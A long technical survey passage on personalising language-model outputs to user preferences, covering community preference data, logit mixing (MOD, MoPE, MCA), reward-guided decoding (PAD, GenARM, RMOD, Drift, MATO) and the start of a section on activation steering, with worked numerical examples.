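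The newest models tested are from 2025, so the results may understate what late-2026 models can do. Some errors probably also come from the data, because Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, and Lin and Wei had to estimate the underlying votes. Even Kumar and colleagues' reward models, which were trained on Reddit votes, picked the more upvoted of two comments only about 65% of the time.

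Models did worse on small communities, whose members a general model is also least likely to suit. They did best when they received actual conversations from the community, less well with a summary, and worst with only basic information about the forum. This fits the GPO result that a group's answers are more useful than its label.

Another task asked models to identify the community from a question, its possible answers and the distribution of support among them. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the distribution. It mostly recognised the topic and style of the text, so its accuracy is not evidence that it understood the community's preferences.

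### The stereotyping objection

If a model's only information about a user is that they belong to the 60–40 group, and it gives the majority answer, it will be wrong for 40 people in every 100. If the group label triggers a stereotype, the model can be wrong about the majority as well. Kumar and colleagues warn that such models can reinforce echo chambers and alienate members who disagree with their community. Zhao and colleagues add that a method that reproduces a group's preferences will also reproduce the harmful ones. Group training may also make a model agree too readily with its users.

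One reply is that a model without group information isn't neutral either. ComPO's advantage over ordinary DPO was large for r/Conservative and clear for r/AskWomen (51.1% to 36.7%), and Kumar and colleagues suggest that general models tend to under-represent both. This is a good reason to let users choose a community's style, but a much weaker one for assigning them a style because of their age or religion.

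Another reply is to rely on answers instead of labels, as GPO does, so that the size of the difference between groups comes from what people said rather than from the model's associations. But accurate data about the group still lead to the wrong answer for 40 of its members. Using each person's own answers is a more complete solution. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPO on individuals, using 12 of each person's 30 survey answers as context, and it predicted the rest better than the other methods across 15 topics.

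Group information can still help before a user has revealed any preferences, provided that the system quickly gives more weight to the user's own choices. Suppose a new member of the 60–40 group chooses a detailed answer over a short one. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a detail reader makes this choice 88% of the time and a brevity reader 12%. The probability that the user wants detail rises from 40% to 0.4 × 0.88 / (0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12) ≈ 83%, so a single choice is enough to outweigh the group's majority preference. Stereotyping becomes a serious problem when the system never makes this update, as happens when the group's name is its only input.

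Developers can also measure whether a label makes the model exaggerate. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers, with and without the label. Suppose a group splits 60–40 on a question, and the model splits 50–50 without the label and 90–10 with it. The label moves the model in the right direction, but the error in the majority answer's share grows from 10 percentage points to 30. The test should also include questions on which groups hardly differ, because the label should barely change the model's answers there.

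The survey estimate of a group's answers is also uncertain. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen respondents prefer one answer, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. If 15 of 25 do, it is about 19. Dividing people into narrower groups, for instance by age, religion and region together, reduces the variation within each group but leaves fewer respondents to estimate it from. A difference between two such groups may be only sampling error, and a model trained on it would learn that error as a stereotype.

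## Combining the next-token probabilities of several policies

Merging can miss the user's target because a network's output is not linear in its parameters. The developer can avoid this by leaving the experts as they are and combining their outputs. At each step, every expert computes probabilities for the next token, and a formula combines them into a single set. Shi and colleagues proposed the best-known formula, multi-objective decoding (MOD), in the same 2024 paper as their proof against merging.

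### Recovering the rewards from the experts

If expert k is the best policy for reward r_k, rearranging the KL solution gives

β·log(π_k(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r_k(x,y) − β·log Z_k(x).

The left-hand side contains only the probabilities of two available models. It equals the reward minus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt, so the developer can compare responses without a reward model. Weighting these log-ratios by w_k, adding them up and putting the result into the solution for the user's reward r_w gives

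π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · Π_k (π_k(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(w_k) = Π_k π_k(y|x)^(w_k).

The reference model cancels because the weights sum to one, so the user's target is the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. On a log scale this is a weighted sum, so the method is also called logit mixing (logits are the scores that a network converts into probabilities).

For the equal-weight user, the formula takes the square root of the product of the two experts' probabilities:

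| Response | Brevity expert | Detail expert | Geometric mean | Geometric mean, rescaled | Average of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.695 | 0.094 | 0.256 | 0.354 | 0.395 |
| Balanced | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.292 | 0.211 |
| Detailed | 0.094 | 0.695 | 0.256 | 0.354 | 0.395 |

The rescaled geometric mean matches the target exactly.

The derivation assumes that the experts share a reference model and a value of β. If expert k was trained with its own β_k, its exponent becomes w_k·β_k/β, and the reference model is given an exponent that makes the total one. With exponents of 0.5 for the brevity expert, 0.25 for the detail expert trained at β = 0.5, and 0.25 for the reference model, the product again equals the target exactly.

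The KL penalty also makes it possible to combine the experts. Without it, the brevity expert would always give the short answer and the detail expert the detailed one. Neither expert's probabilities would reflect the balanced answer's score of 1.5 on both rewards, so no formula for combining them could find the compromise. Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which also applies to merging.

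### Multiplying or averaging

Averaging the experts' probabilities produces a different policy. In the example, this is the same as picking one of the two experts at random for each response. The average achieves only about 23% of the target's gain over the reference model on the KL objective.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use KL divergences to explain the difference between the product and the average of the experts' policies. The product is the policy π that minimises the weighted sum of KL(π ‖ π_k), which is large when π often gives responses that are very unlikely under some expert π_k. The average minimises the weighted sum of KL(π_k ‖ π), which is large when π gives too little probability to responses that are likely under some expert. The product therefore favours responses that are reasonably likely under every expert,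 while the average also includes responses that are likely under only one.

For example, suppose the brevity expert assigns probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 to two possible next tokens, and the detail expert assigns them 0.01 and 0.30. The first token has the higher average probability (0.455 against 0.175), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.122 against 0.095), because the detail expert gives the first a probability of only 0.01. The geometric mean therefore suits a user who wants both brevity and detail, provided that the detail expert's low probability reflects a low reward.

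### From whole responses to tokens

The identity holds for whole responses, but applying it directly would require multiplying the policies' probabilities for every possible response and rescaling the results, which is infeasible. A model generates one token at a time, so MOD instead applies the formula to the next-token probabilities and rescales them at each step. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls the whole-response version a global product of experts and the token-by-token version a local one.

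Suppose the short answer has its own first token, while the balanced and detailed answers share a first token and differ at the second. The brevity expert gives the shared token a probability of 0.305, and the detail expert gives it 0.906. Multiplying and rescaling at each step gives the short, balanced and detailed answers probabilities of 0.327, 0.304 and 0.369, whereas their target probabilities are 0.354, 0.292 and 0.354.

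The error comes from the first step. The experts disagree about how to continue after the shared token, so the geometric means of the two continuations sum to only 0.888. The exact product makes the shared token less likely by that factor. Token-by-token rescaling omits this factor, so it favours openings that every expert accepts even when the experts disagree about what should follow.

Chan and colleagues demonstrate this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They combined its predictions after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and generated 200 completions that should suit both. The token-level product gave too little probability to "Carl Sagan" and too much to "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. They then scored the completions after a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for the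 whole-response product and 0.090 for the token-level product. Preference experts trained from the same model probably agree on most tokens, so combining them should produce a smaller error than in this deliberately difficult case.

Chan and colleagues make this correction with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several partial answers in parallel. It weights each one to restore the missing factors, then drops answers with low weights and copies those with high weights. The result approaches the exact product as the number of parallel answers grows, but more answers require more computation.

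MOD also departs from the target because Shi and colleagues take the highest-scoring token at each step instead of sampling. In the example, the equal-weight user therefore gets the detailed answer every time. A developer who wants the target probabilities has to sample. Shi and colleagues justify their choice with a different objective, which is to find the response with the highest probability under the reference model among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. The user doesn't choose the threshold.

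### How MOD compares with merging and retraining

Shi and colleagues' main result is that their method earned a 12.8% higher reward than merging when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour had equal weights. They tested it on about 2,000 prompts, using three LLaMA-2 7B experts trained with PPO. The table adds two comparisons calculated from the separate experts' scores.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
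|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Merging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| A random expert for each response | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Humour expert alone | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

The difference is 0.05 points, and the percentage depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 1 to every reward would reduce the percentage to 3.6%. MOD also has the opposite bias to merging. It is less helpful than random switching but has more of the other two qualities. The derivation maximises reward minus the KL penalty, so the humour expert's higher average doesn't contradict it. But Shi and colleagues could not measure the penalty, because MOD with greedy selection has no sampling probabilities to compare with the reference model's.

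MOD had a higher weighted reward than merging in seven of ten weightings of the three rewards. The three weightings where merging did better all gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4, which is consistent with the merged model's bias towards helpfulness.

Retraining still beat MOD in some cases. MORLHF had a better Pareto front when the two objectives were harmlessness and humour, and MODPO was slightly ahead on a safety task. This may be because the formula assumes each expert is optimal for its reward, while these experts had only 100 batches of PPO training. Shi and colleagues give a bound for imperfect experts, but it grows with the largest error in any response's log-probability. If an expert's log-probabilities are off by 0.01 per token in the same direction, the error reaches 2 after 200 tokens, so the bound is of little use for long answers.

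They also tested experts whose training they had deliberately stopped early, repeating the test for each of four penalties. MOD had a higher average score than merging for every penalty, but the best single expert beat MOD for two of them.

Because MOD combines only outputs, the experts can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, which cannot be merged by adding their parameters. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on coding, up from 41.7 for that model alone, and the mathematics score rose from 33 to 44. But with roughly equal weights, the coding score fell to 22.0, lower than that of any of the three models alone.

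### Negative weights

The derivation only requires the weights to sum to one, so some can be negative. A negative weight steers the output away from a quality, so a user could get shorter answers from an expert trained to write long ones. MOD still produced coherent text with the weights of 5 and −4 that broke the merged model.

The same property lets a safety expert make answers more harmful when its weight is negative. When the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness changed from 1 and 0 to 5 and −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. A model trained to avoid harmful responses contains enough information to favour them, so a developer who lets users set weights should at least block negative weights on safety experts.

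### Memory, computation and tokenizers

Combining three experts takes three forward passes (runs of the network) for every token, while a merged model takes one. The developer also has to keep all the experts in memory. LoRA adapters reduce the memory needed, since the experts can share one copy of the original model, but each expert still needs its own forward pass.

Another way to save computation is to train small experts and use them to steer a large model. This method multiplies the large model's next-token probabilities by Π_k (π_k/π_ref)^(w_k), where the experts π_k and the reference model π_ref are all small. Shi and colleagues derive this version from proxy-tuning, an earlier method that uses a single small expert, but don't test it with several objectives.

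Mixing compares more favourably with merging when there are many users. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations* that the same few experts can process everyone's requests together, with only the mixing weights differing between users, while merging needs a separate model for each setting of those weights.

The experts must also share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. If one model treats "concise" as a single token and another splits it in two, their next-token probabilities are for different pieces of text. Chan and colleagues avoid this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. A byte is smaller than most tokens, so generation takes more steps.

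### Mixture of Preference Experts

MOD uses the same weights at every token, although a joke may depend on a few words and the rest of the answer may need little humour. Mixture of Preference Experts (MoPE), the method of Zhou, Luo and colleagues, lets a small network choose the weights at each step. The network has 160 million parameters. It reads the prompt, the user's stated preferences and the answer so far, then outputs weights α₁, …, α_n that sum to one. The next-token probability is

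α₁π₁ + … + α_nπ_n,

so MoPE averages probabilities instead of multiplying them.

Reinforcement learning trains only the small network, while the experts stay frozen. For each preference, a reward model estimates the probability that the new answer would beat a fixed reference answer, under the Bradley–Terry assumption. The training reward is the average of these probabilities, which are on a common scale even when the reward models' scores are not. Training on the average of the raw scores instead gave a win rate of 54.47%, lower than the 56.45% from weighting the experts equally without any training.

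Zhou, Luo and colleagues repeated the Personalized Soups experiment with GPT-4 as the only judge.

| Method | Average win rate (%) | MoPE's reported win rate against it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B without the preferences | 19.28 | 83.11 |
| Tulu-7B with the preferences in its prompt | 54.47 | 61.13 |
| Personalized Soups | 55.90 | 54.59 |
| One policy trained on all eight combinations | 60.93 | 49.15 |
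| MoPE | 62.00 | – |

Zhou, Luo and colleagues conclude that MoPE is the best method, but the jointly trained policy narrowly beat it in their direct comparison. The ranking also depends on which of the paper's inconsistent win rates are correct. The win rates exclude ties, so the two rates for a pair of methods should sum to 100%, but the paper reports 46.44% for the prompted model against MoPE and 61.13% for MoPE against the prompted model. If the rates reported for the other methods are correct, MoPE's average is about 59.4% and the jointly trained policy ranks first. MoPE beats merging by a few percentage points either way.

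Zhou, Luo and colleagues also compared multiplying and averaging the experts' probabilities with equal, untrained weights. Averaging did slightly better, at 56.45% compared with 54.58% for multiplying, which they did by mixing logits. The difference may be noise, or averaging may help because a friendly phrase can be chosen when one expert gives it a high probability, even if the others give it a very low one. The paper suggests that adding unnormalised logits may change the distribution too drastically. This is unlikely to be the reason, because the most likely token was always chosen, and that token stays the same when a constant is added to all of an expert's logits or when every expert's logits are scaled by the same positive factor.

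Chan and colleagues found the opposite across a range of text generation tasks, where the product and similar formulas consistently beat averaging. Those tasks reward correct answers, and agreement between models is a clearer sign of correctness than of good style. The KL derivation still supports using the product when the user has stated numerical weights. MoPE doesn't take such weights, since its training gives all the stated preferences equal importance.

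### Contrastive prompts in place of experts

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduces Multi-objective Contrastive Alignment (MCA), which runs one model under two prompts for each objective instead of using trained experts. The expert prompt encourages the desired quality, and the adversarial prompt discourages it.

To write the prompts, they sample several responses to a question and score them with a reward model. They show the model the best responses as examples to get better ones, and the worst to get worse ones, and repeat until the set stops changing. GPT-4 then reads the best and worst responses to the questions with the widest range of scores, and writes one instruction that would lead to the best responses and another that would lead to the worst.

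During generation, MCA divides a token's probability under the expert prompt by its probability under the adversarial prompt. With several objectives, it makes the next-token probability proportional to the weighted sum of these ratios. A token that is very unlikely under both prompts can still have a large ratio (0.0001 / 0.000001 = 100), so MCA excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability.

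MCA adds ratios whereas MOD multiplies, and this can change which token ranks higher. Suppose one token has ratios of 10 for brevity and 0.1 for detail, and another has ratios of 2 for both. With equal weights, MCA scores them 5.05 and 2, so it ranks the first token higher even though that token helps brevity at the expense of detail. The geometric means are 1 and 2, so multiplication would rank the second token higher. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would follow the derivation more closely, with each log-ratio serving as a rough estimate of a reward.

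MCA raised the helpfulness of the small model Phi-2 from 1.43 to 1.76 and its harmlessness from −0.53 to −0.20 when used for one objective at a time. The gains were less reliable on LLaMA-2 7B, where harmlessness on a second dataset stayed at about −0.55. Fu and colleagues also found that just naming the desired quality in the prompt worked less well, and so did leaving out the adversarial prompts. MCA also improved the fronts of merged and retrained models, so a developer can use it on top of either.

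MCA needs only one model in memory, but it runs four forward passes per token for two objectives and six for three. It also needs a reward model for each objective, at least while the developer writes the prompts. Fu and colleagues also used reward models to evaluate the results, and did not ask people whether they noticed the requested trade-off.

### More recent comparisons

Merging and MOD are still standard baselines in 2026. *LLMdoctor* (2026) and *Swiss-Knife* (2026) propose other ways of controlling a model during generation and compare them with both. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), which looks for a small set of policies that can serve many users, uses MOD to generate answers for each weighting it considers.

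*Evolutionary Soups* combines the experts inside the network instead. At each layer, the model computes the shared part once and adds the experts' LoRA updates, using coefficients that a small gating network sets based on the text so far. An evolutionary search produces many such gating networks with different trade-offs, and the user's weights determine which one to use. The method had a larger hypervolume than the other controllable methods, including merging and MOD, on all three tasks tested. It also avoids a full pass for every expert. However, the search has to generate and score a lot of text before the method can be used, and it must be repeated when an expert is added.

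## Guiding a frozen model with rewards during decoding

Guided decoding keeps one model frozen and adjusts its next-token probabilities using an estimate of the reward each token will lead to. The same base model can then serve every user, without the separately trained policy for each reward that logit mixing needs. However, the developer needs a way to estimate the reward.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

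Reward models score finished responses. Suppose a brevity reward counts words, and the language model has written "A hash table stores values under keys". Any next word makes this fragment one word longer, so the reward can't distinguish a word that leads to a quick ending from one that opens a long list. A learned reward model has a similar weakness because it was trained on complete answers, so its scores for fragments may mean little.

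A value function fills this gap. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, define the value V_k of a partial response as the expected reward r_k of the finished response if the frozen model generates the rest. To estimate it, they sample several complete responses per prompt from the frozen model and score each one with the reward models. They then train a small network, with one output per reward, to predict these final scores from every prefix of the response. Training minimises the squared error, so the best prediction for a prefix is the average final score of the responses that continue it.

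For a user with weights w, the value of adding token a to the text so far is V_w(a) = w₁V₁(a) + … + w_K V_K(a). Guided decoding then applies the KL solution to a single step, with the value in place of the reward:

π(a | x, y_<t) ∝ π_ref(a | x, y_<t) · exp(V_w(a)/β),

where y_<t is the text so far and π_ref is the frozen model.

### One step with three tokens

Suppose the hash-table answer can continue with a full stop, "by" (which starts a short explanation) or a colon (which starts a long list). The user's weights are 0.3 for brevity and 0.7 for detail. The last three columns give the guided probabilities.

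| Next token | Frozen model | Brevity value | Detail value | Weighted value | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.361 | 0.242 | 0.003 |
| "by" | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.26 | 0.365 | 0.410 | 0.310 |
| Colon | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.38 | 0.274 | 0.348 | 0.687 |

At β = 0.5, the rule multiplies the frozen model's probabilities by e^1.48 ≈ 4.39, e^2.52 ≈ 12.43 and e^2.76 ≈ 15.80. The products are 2.20, 3.73 and 3.16, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. The colon has the highest value, but "by" is the most likely choice because the frozen model gives it a higher probability than the colon. At β = 0.1, the values outweigh the frozen model's probabilities.

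Even with perfect value estimates, the rule only approximates the user's target policy. In the three-answer example with β = 1, suppose again that the balanced and detailed answers share a first token. After that token, the frozen model writes the balanced answer a third of the time, so the token's average brevity reward is 0.5. For a reader who values only brevity, the rule then gives the short answer a probability of 0.749, while the target is 0.695. The average undervalues the shared token because it is calculated as if guidance stopped there, when the next step will also favour the balanced answer. The exact value, β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β), is 0.770 here.

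However, the average of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their separate averages, so a developer can train one value function per reward and combine them for any user. The exact values do not add up in this way.

### Learning a reward for each token

A value network that scores the text with a candidate token appended must run once for each candidate. Several methods avoid this by using a language model as the reward model, since a language model scores every token in its vocabulary in one forward pass.

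*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains one personalised reward model for all preferences. The model represents each possible token by a list of features φ, and each preference by a list of weights w_p that indicate how desirable each feature is. The token's reward is the weighted sum of its features. The features are log-ratios between the trained reward model and the model it was trained from, like the log-ratios that logit mixing uses to recover rewards.

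The reward model is trained on comparisons in two stages. The first holds w_p fixed and learns general features. The second freezes those features and trains only a small extra part of the network to predict w_p from the preference. During generation, the reward model scores only the frozen model's most likely next tokens.

A new preference needs only a new w_p. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest ones already covered. Their argument uses the linearity of values in the weights when the policy is fixed. Optimal values are not exactly linear, because the best policy changes with the weights. They report that PAD follows personal preferences better than methods that train the policy, and that the same reward model works with different base models.

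*GenARM* (2024) uses an autoregressive reward model, which is a language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards. As *PARM* (2025) defines it, the reward of a response is

r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t),

where π_θ is the reward model. It learns from comparisons between pairs of the base model's responses. Each token contributes its own term, so an unfinished answer has a score as well. Inserting that term into the guidance rule multiplies the frozen model's probability by π_θ(a | x, y_<t)^(1/β).

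This is logit mixing in which the frozen model is one of the models being mixed, so it has the same rescaling error and also needs a shared tokenizer.

With several objectives, GenARM and PARM apply the user's weights in different places. *UniARM* (2026) explains that GenARM combines separately trained reward models, while PARM combines preference-specific parts of a single reward model's parameters. The table shows the consequences for K objectives, and its numbers of passes are derived from the formulas.

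| Method | Reward models to train | Extra forward passes per token | Where the preference enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 1 | 2 (the reward model and its starting point) | Weights on learned features |
| GenARM | K | K | Weights on the reward models' log-probabilities |
| PARM | 1 | 1 | Weights on parts of the reward model's parameters |

PARM therefore takes less compute to run with many objectives. But a new objective is probably easier to add with GenARM, just as it is easier to add one to a set of separate experts than to adapters trained as a mixture.

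### Protecting the worst-served objective

All these methods need the user's weights. Son and colleagues' method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), is for cases where nobody knows them. It looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable weights:

max over π, min over w of [ w₁V₁(π) + … + w_K V_K(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ],

where V_k(π) is the expected value of reward k if π writes the next block of text. This is a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other puts weight on whatever that policy does badly.

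For fixed weights, the best policy is the guidance rule. Once we substitute it, we only need to find the weights that minimise the average of exp(V_w/β) over the blocks the frozen model might write. This problem is easy to solve because it is convex and has only one unknown per reward. At the solution, all rewards with positive weight have the same expected value, and those with zero weight have expected values at least as high.

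In practice, the frozen model writes 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, and the value network scores them. RMOD starts with equal weights, adjusts them in small steps, and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. It then repeats this for the next block.

Suppose there are only three candidate blocks, all equally likely under the frozen model, and β = 1. The minimising weights are then 0.32 for helpfulness and 0.68 for harmlessness.

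| Candidate block | Helpfulness value | Harmlessness value | Total with equal weights | Total with RMOD's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions, no warning | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.50 | 0.96 |
| B: main steps with a warning | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| C: polite refusal | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.36 |

Equal weighting picks A, whose high helpfulness makes up for its harmlessness value of zero, while RMOD picks B. Sampling from the guided policies instead of taking the top block would give average values of 1.70 for helpfulness and 0.99 for harmlessness with equal weights, and 1.28 for both with RMOD's weights.

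RMOD's choice depends on where each reward scale has its zero. Adding 2 to every harmlessness value would not change the choice made by a weighted sum with fixed weights, but RMOD would switch to A because helpfulness would become the lower reward. Son and colleagues normalise the rewards in their experiment with five objectives for this kind of reason. RMOD also gives everyone who asks the same question the same trade-off, so it is a sensible default for an unknown user but a poor fit for someone who has stated a preference.

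Son and colleagues tested RMOD with Gemma 2 2B on 1,024 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. RMOD achieved a reward of 1.27 on the worse-served objective, compared with 1.12 for guided decoding with equal weights. Merged models and logit mixing did worse than both. GPT-4o also scored each answer on the two objectives, and an answer won if its lower score beat the frozen model's lower score. RMOD won 59.1% of the time and equal weighting 57.6%. With about 1,000 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the judge's scores don't establish that RMOD is better than equal weighting. Both methods did worse as the number of objectives rose to ten, since improving one objective is then more likely to harm another.

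### Inferring attributes from a few choices

Users may not know their weights either, even when their choices show a clear pattern. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates a user's preferences from 50 to 100 comparisons without training a reward model.

Drift starts with about 40 attributes, such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical". To score a response on one of them, it uses a small language model to compute the response's log-probability twice, once with the prompt "You are an AI assistant" and once with the attribute added, as in "You are an emotional AI assistant". The difference is the attribute's reward. If a response becomes more likely when the prompt asks for emotion, Drift treats it as emotional.

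For each attribute i, let d_i be the average score of the responses the user chose minus the average score of those they rejected. Drift chooses the attribute weights p that maximise Σ_i p_i·d_i, with the squares of the weights summing to one. The solution is p_i = d_i/‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of the vector of differences. A new comparison therefore requires updating a few averages but no retraining.

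One participant in PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices between model responses, used language models only for learning languages. For this participant, the differences included 1.46 for "concise", −1.19 for "old-fashioned", −1.10 for "exclamatory" and −1.09 for "proverb". If these four were the only attributes, their weights would be 0.60, −0.49, −0.45 and −0.45. Unlike ordinary preference weights, these weights can be negative and do not sum to one.

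Because the formula treats each attribute separately, two near-synonyms such as "concise" and "brief" would both get a large weight, and a preference for brevity would be counted twice. Because p has a fixed length, Drift estimates the direction of a preference but not its strength, which the developer has to set through β.

During generation, Drift uses only the seven attributes with the largest weights p_i, positive or negative. For each possible next token, it adds (1/β)·Σ_i p_i·(h_i − h_base) to the large model's logit, where h_i and h_base are the small model's logits with and without attribute i in the prompt. Each token takes one pass through the large model and eight through the small one.

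Kim and colleagues found that Drift with 50 comparisons predicted a simulated user's choices better than a reward model trained on 500. They also guided Llama 8B with a 1-billion-parameter model, using 100 comparisons per simulated user, and measured how often each method's answers beat those of the unguided model:

| Method | Win rate, reward model as judge (%) | Win rate, GPT as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
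| Drift | 61 | 63 |
| Directional Preference Alignment | 55 | 56 |
| DPO | 53 | 52 |
| Best of 10 responses | 53 | 54 |
| PPO | 48 | 45 |

The simulated users make these results less convincing. GPT-4 played each user when labelling the comparisons, the reward model used as a judge was trained on those labels, and the second judge was also a GPT model. The test on real people covered only six PRISM participants and, apart from some example answers, measured only how well their choices were predicted. Kim and colleagues also did not try the obvious alternative of listing the seven attributes in the large model's own prompt.

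### Objectives written in plain language

MATO starts from what users say they want. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, let the user write each objective as a sentence, such as "explain concepts for a beginner", and give it a weight. Like Drift, MATO uses prompts instead of trained reward models, but the guided model supplies its own rewards. The reward of a token for objective k is

β · log( π_ref(a | x, y_<t, c_k) / π_ref(a | x, y_<t) ),

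where c_k is the written objective. MATO keeps a running total R_k of these rewards over the text so far and uses it to adjust the user's weights before each token:

w_k* ∝ w_k · exp(−R_k/τ).

An objective that has fallen behind gets more weight, and the positive number τ controls how much more. At τ = 1, if a user weights expertise and accessibility equally and expertise leads by one point, the weights become 0.27 for expertise and 0.73 for accessibility.

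This correction can also counteract the user's preferences. If the user sets weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the adjusted weights become equal when the first objective's total is 1.39 points higher than the second's, even though the user wanted to favour the first. The totals may not be comparable either, because Luo and colleagues' derivation leaves a different unknown constant in each reward.

MATO then raises the model's probabilities under each objective to the power of that objective's adjusted weight, and multiplies them together with the model's probabilities under a single prompt that lists all the objectives. Finally, it makes 80 small updates that push the combined distribution further from the unprompted model's, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The earlier steps require K + 2 forward passes for K objectives, and the updates require no more.

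Luo and colleagues include a comparison with plain prompting, which many papers on personalisation lack. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it met each objective. OPAD, an earlier method, amplifies the effect of a single prompt that contains every objective.

| Objectives | Plain prompt | OPAD | MATO | Plain prompt, seconds per token | MATO, seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
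| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.28 | 4.30 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.36 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

With two objectives, MATO takes twice as long as a plain prompt for almost no gain, and Luo and colleagues say that prompting may be preferable for two to four objectives when speed matters. MATO's advantage is clearer with six or more objectives. These times assume that the passes for different objectives run in parallel. If the passes run one after another, they take 0.16 seconds per token with two objectives and 0.56 with ten.

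MATO also improved on the plain prompt with a larger model, scoring 4.63 against 4.24 on Qwen3-32B with four objectives. OPAD scored 4.57, so most of that gain came from amplifying the prompt rather than balancing the objectives.

Prompted models also followed numerical weights poorly. When Luo and colleagues varied the balance between helpfulness and humour, prompted models produced an unevenly spread front, while MATO's rewards followed the weights more closely. This supports the suspicion that written preferences are better for naming qualities than for specifying how to balance them.

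MATO depends on the model understanding each objective. Its rewards ranked the objectives in the same order as an AI judge's scores in 66% to 72% of cases, and nobody has checked the rewards against human ratings.

### When guidance is too strong or too slow

A low β amplifies the reward estimates, including their errors. Suppose the frozen model gives a nonsensical token a probability of 0.001, and the value function overestimates that token by one point. At β = 1, the error multiplies the token's odds by 2.7, so it remains unlikely. At β = 0.1, the error multiplies them by about 22,000, and the token becomes almost certain. Decoding then continues from text that neither the frozen model nor the value function was trained on, so further errors are likely.

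The experiments show milder signs of this problem. Drift raised the average uncertainty of the next token from 0.27 to 0.63 bits, and Kim and colleagues warn that this makes unreliable tokens more likely. They recommend sampling only from the most probable tokens. PAD similarly scores only the frozen model's top candidates. RMOD's candidate blocks come from the frozen model, so each should be fluent, but they may not fit together perfectly. Scoring whole blocks also lets the frozen model and the value network use different tokenizers. For example, Son and colleagues guided Gemma with a value network based on GPT-2.

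A flawed reward model can still overrate fluent text. Son and colleagues tested this by generating several complete answers and keeping the one with the highest harmlessness reward. GPT-4o chose that answer over the frozen model's in 52.7% of cases with 4 candidates, but in only 51.1% with 16. They attribute the decline to over-optimisation, in which having more candidates makes it more likely that the selected answer is one the reward model overrates. However, the difference is within the margin of error, and selecting by the helpfulness reward worked better with 16 candidates than with 2.

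Judges can overrate answers too. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a sentence containing the words "bench", "kid", "line", "ride" and "sit". MATO's answer opens with the ungrammatical "The bench kid line ride sit", then vividly describes children around benches. GPT-4o gave it 3 to 5 points on each of the user's four preferences, because the scoring rules covered style and content but not whether the answer did what the user asked. A separate check of helpfulness found no general decline. On Qwen3-8B, MATO scored 4.33 and the plain prompt scored 4.28. Developers should run such a check whenever they increase the guidance strength.

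The most predictable drawback of guidance is slower generation. In Son and colleagues' experiment, generating 100 tokens took 0.32 seconds without guidance, 3.14 seconds with guidance at fixed weights, and 3.28 seconds with RMOD. Solving the game adds less than 5% to the time taken with fixed weights, and nearly all the delay comes from generating and scoring 16 candidates for every block. Larger blocks need fewer evaluations but give less control. When blocks were 256 tokens long, the length of a whole answer in this experiment, RMOD's reward on the worse-served objective fell from 1.27 to 0.80.

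Son and colleagues recovered the base model's speed by fine-tuning it on RMOD's answers to 16,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model took 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens, as before, and won 57.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, close to RMOD's 59.1%. This suits a default that every user shares, but if users had their own preference weights, each set would need a separate training run, which guided decoding was meant to avoid.

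## Steering a model's internal activations

Activation steering adds a vector to the internal numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities, whereas guided decoding adjusts those probabilities afterwards. Once the vector exists, applying it takes one addition per token and no extra forward passes.

### Adding a direction to the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. The running total is called the residual stream.

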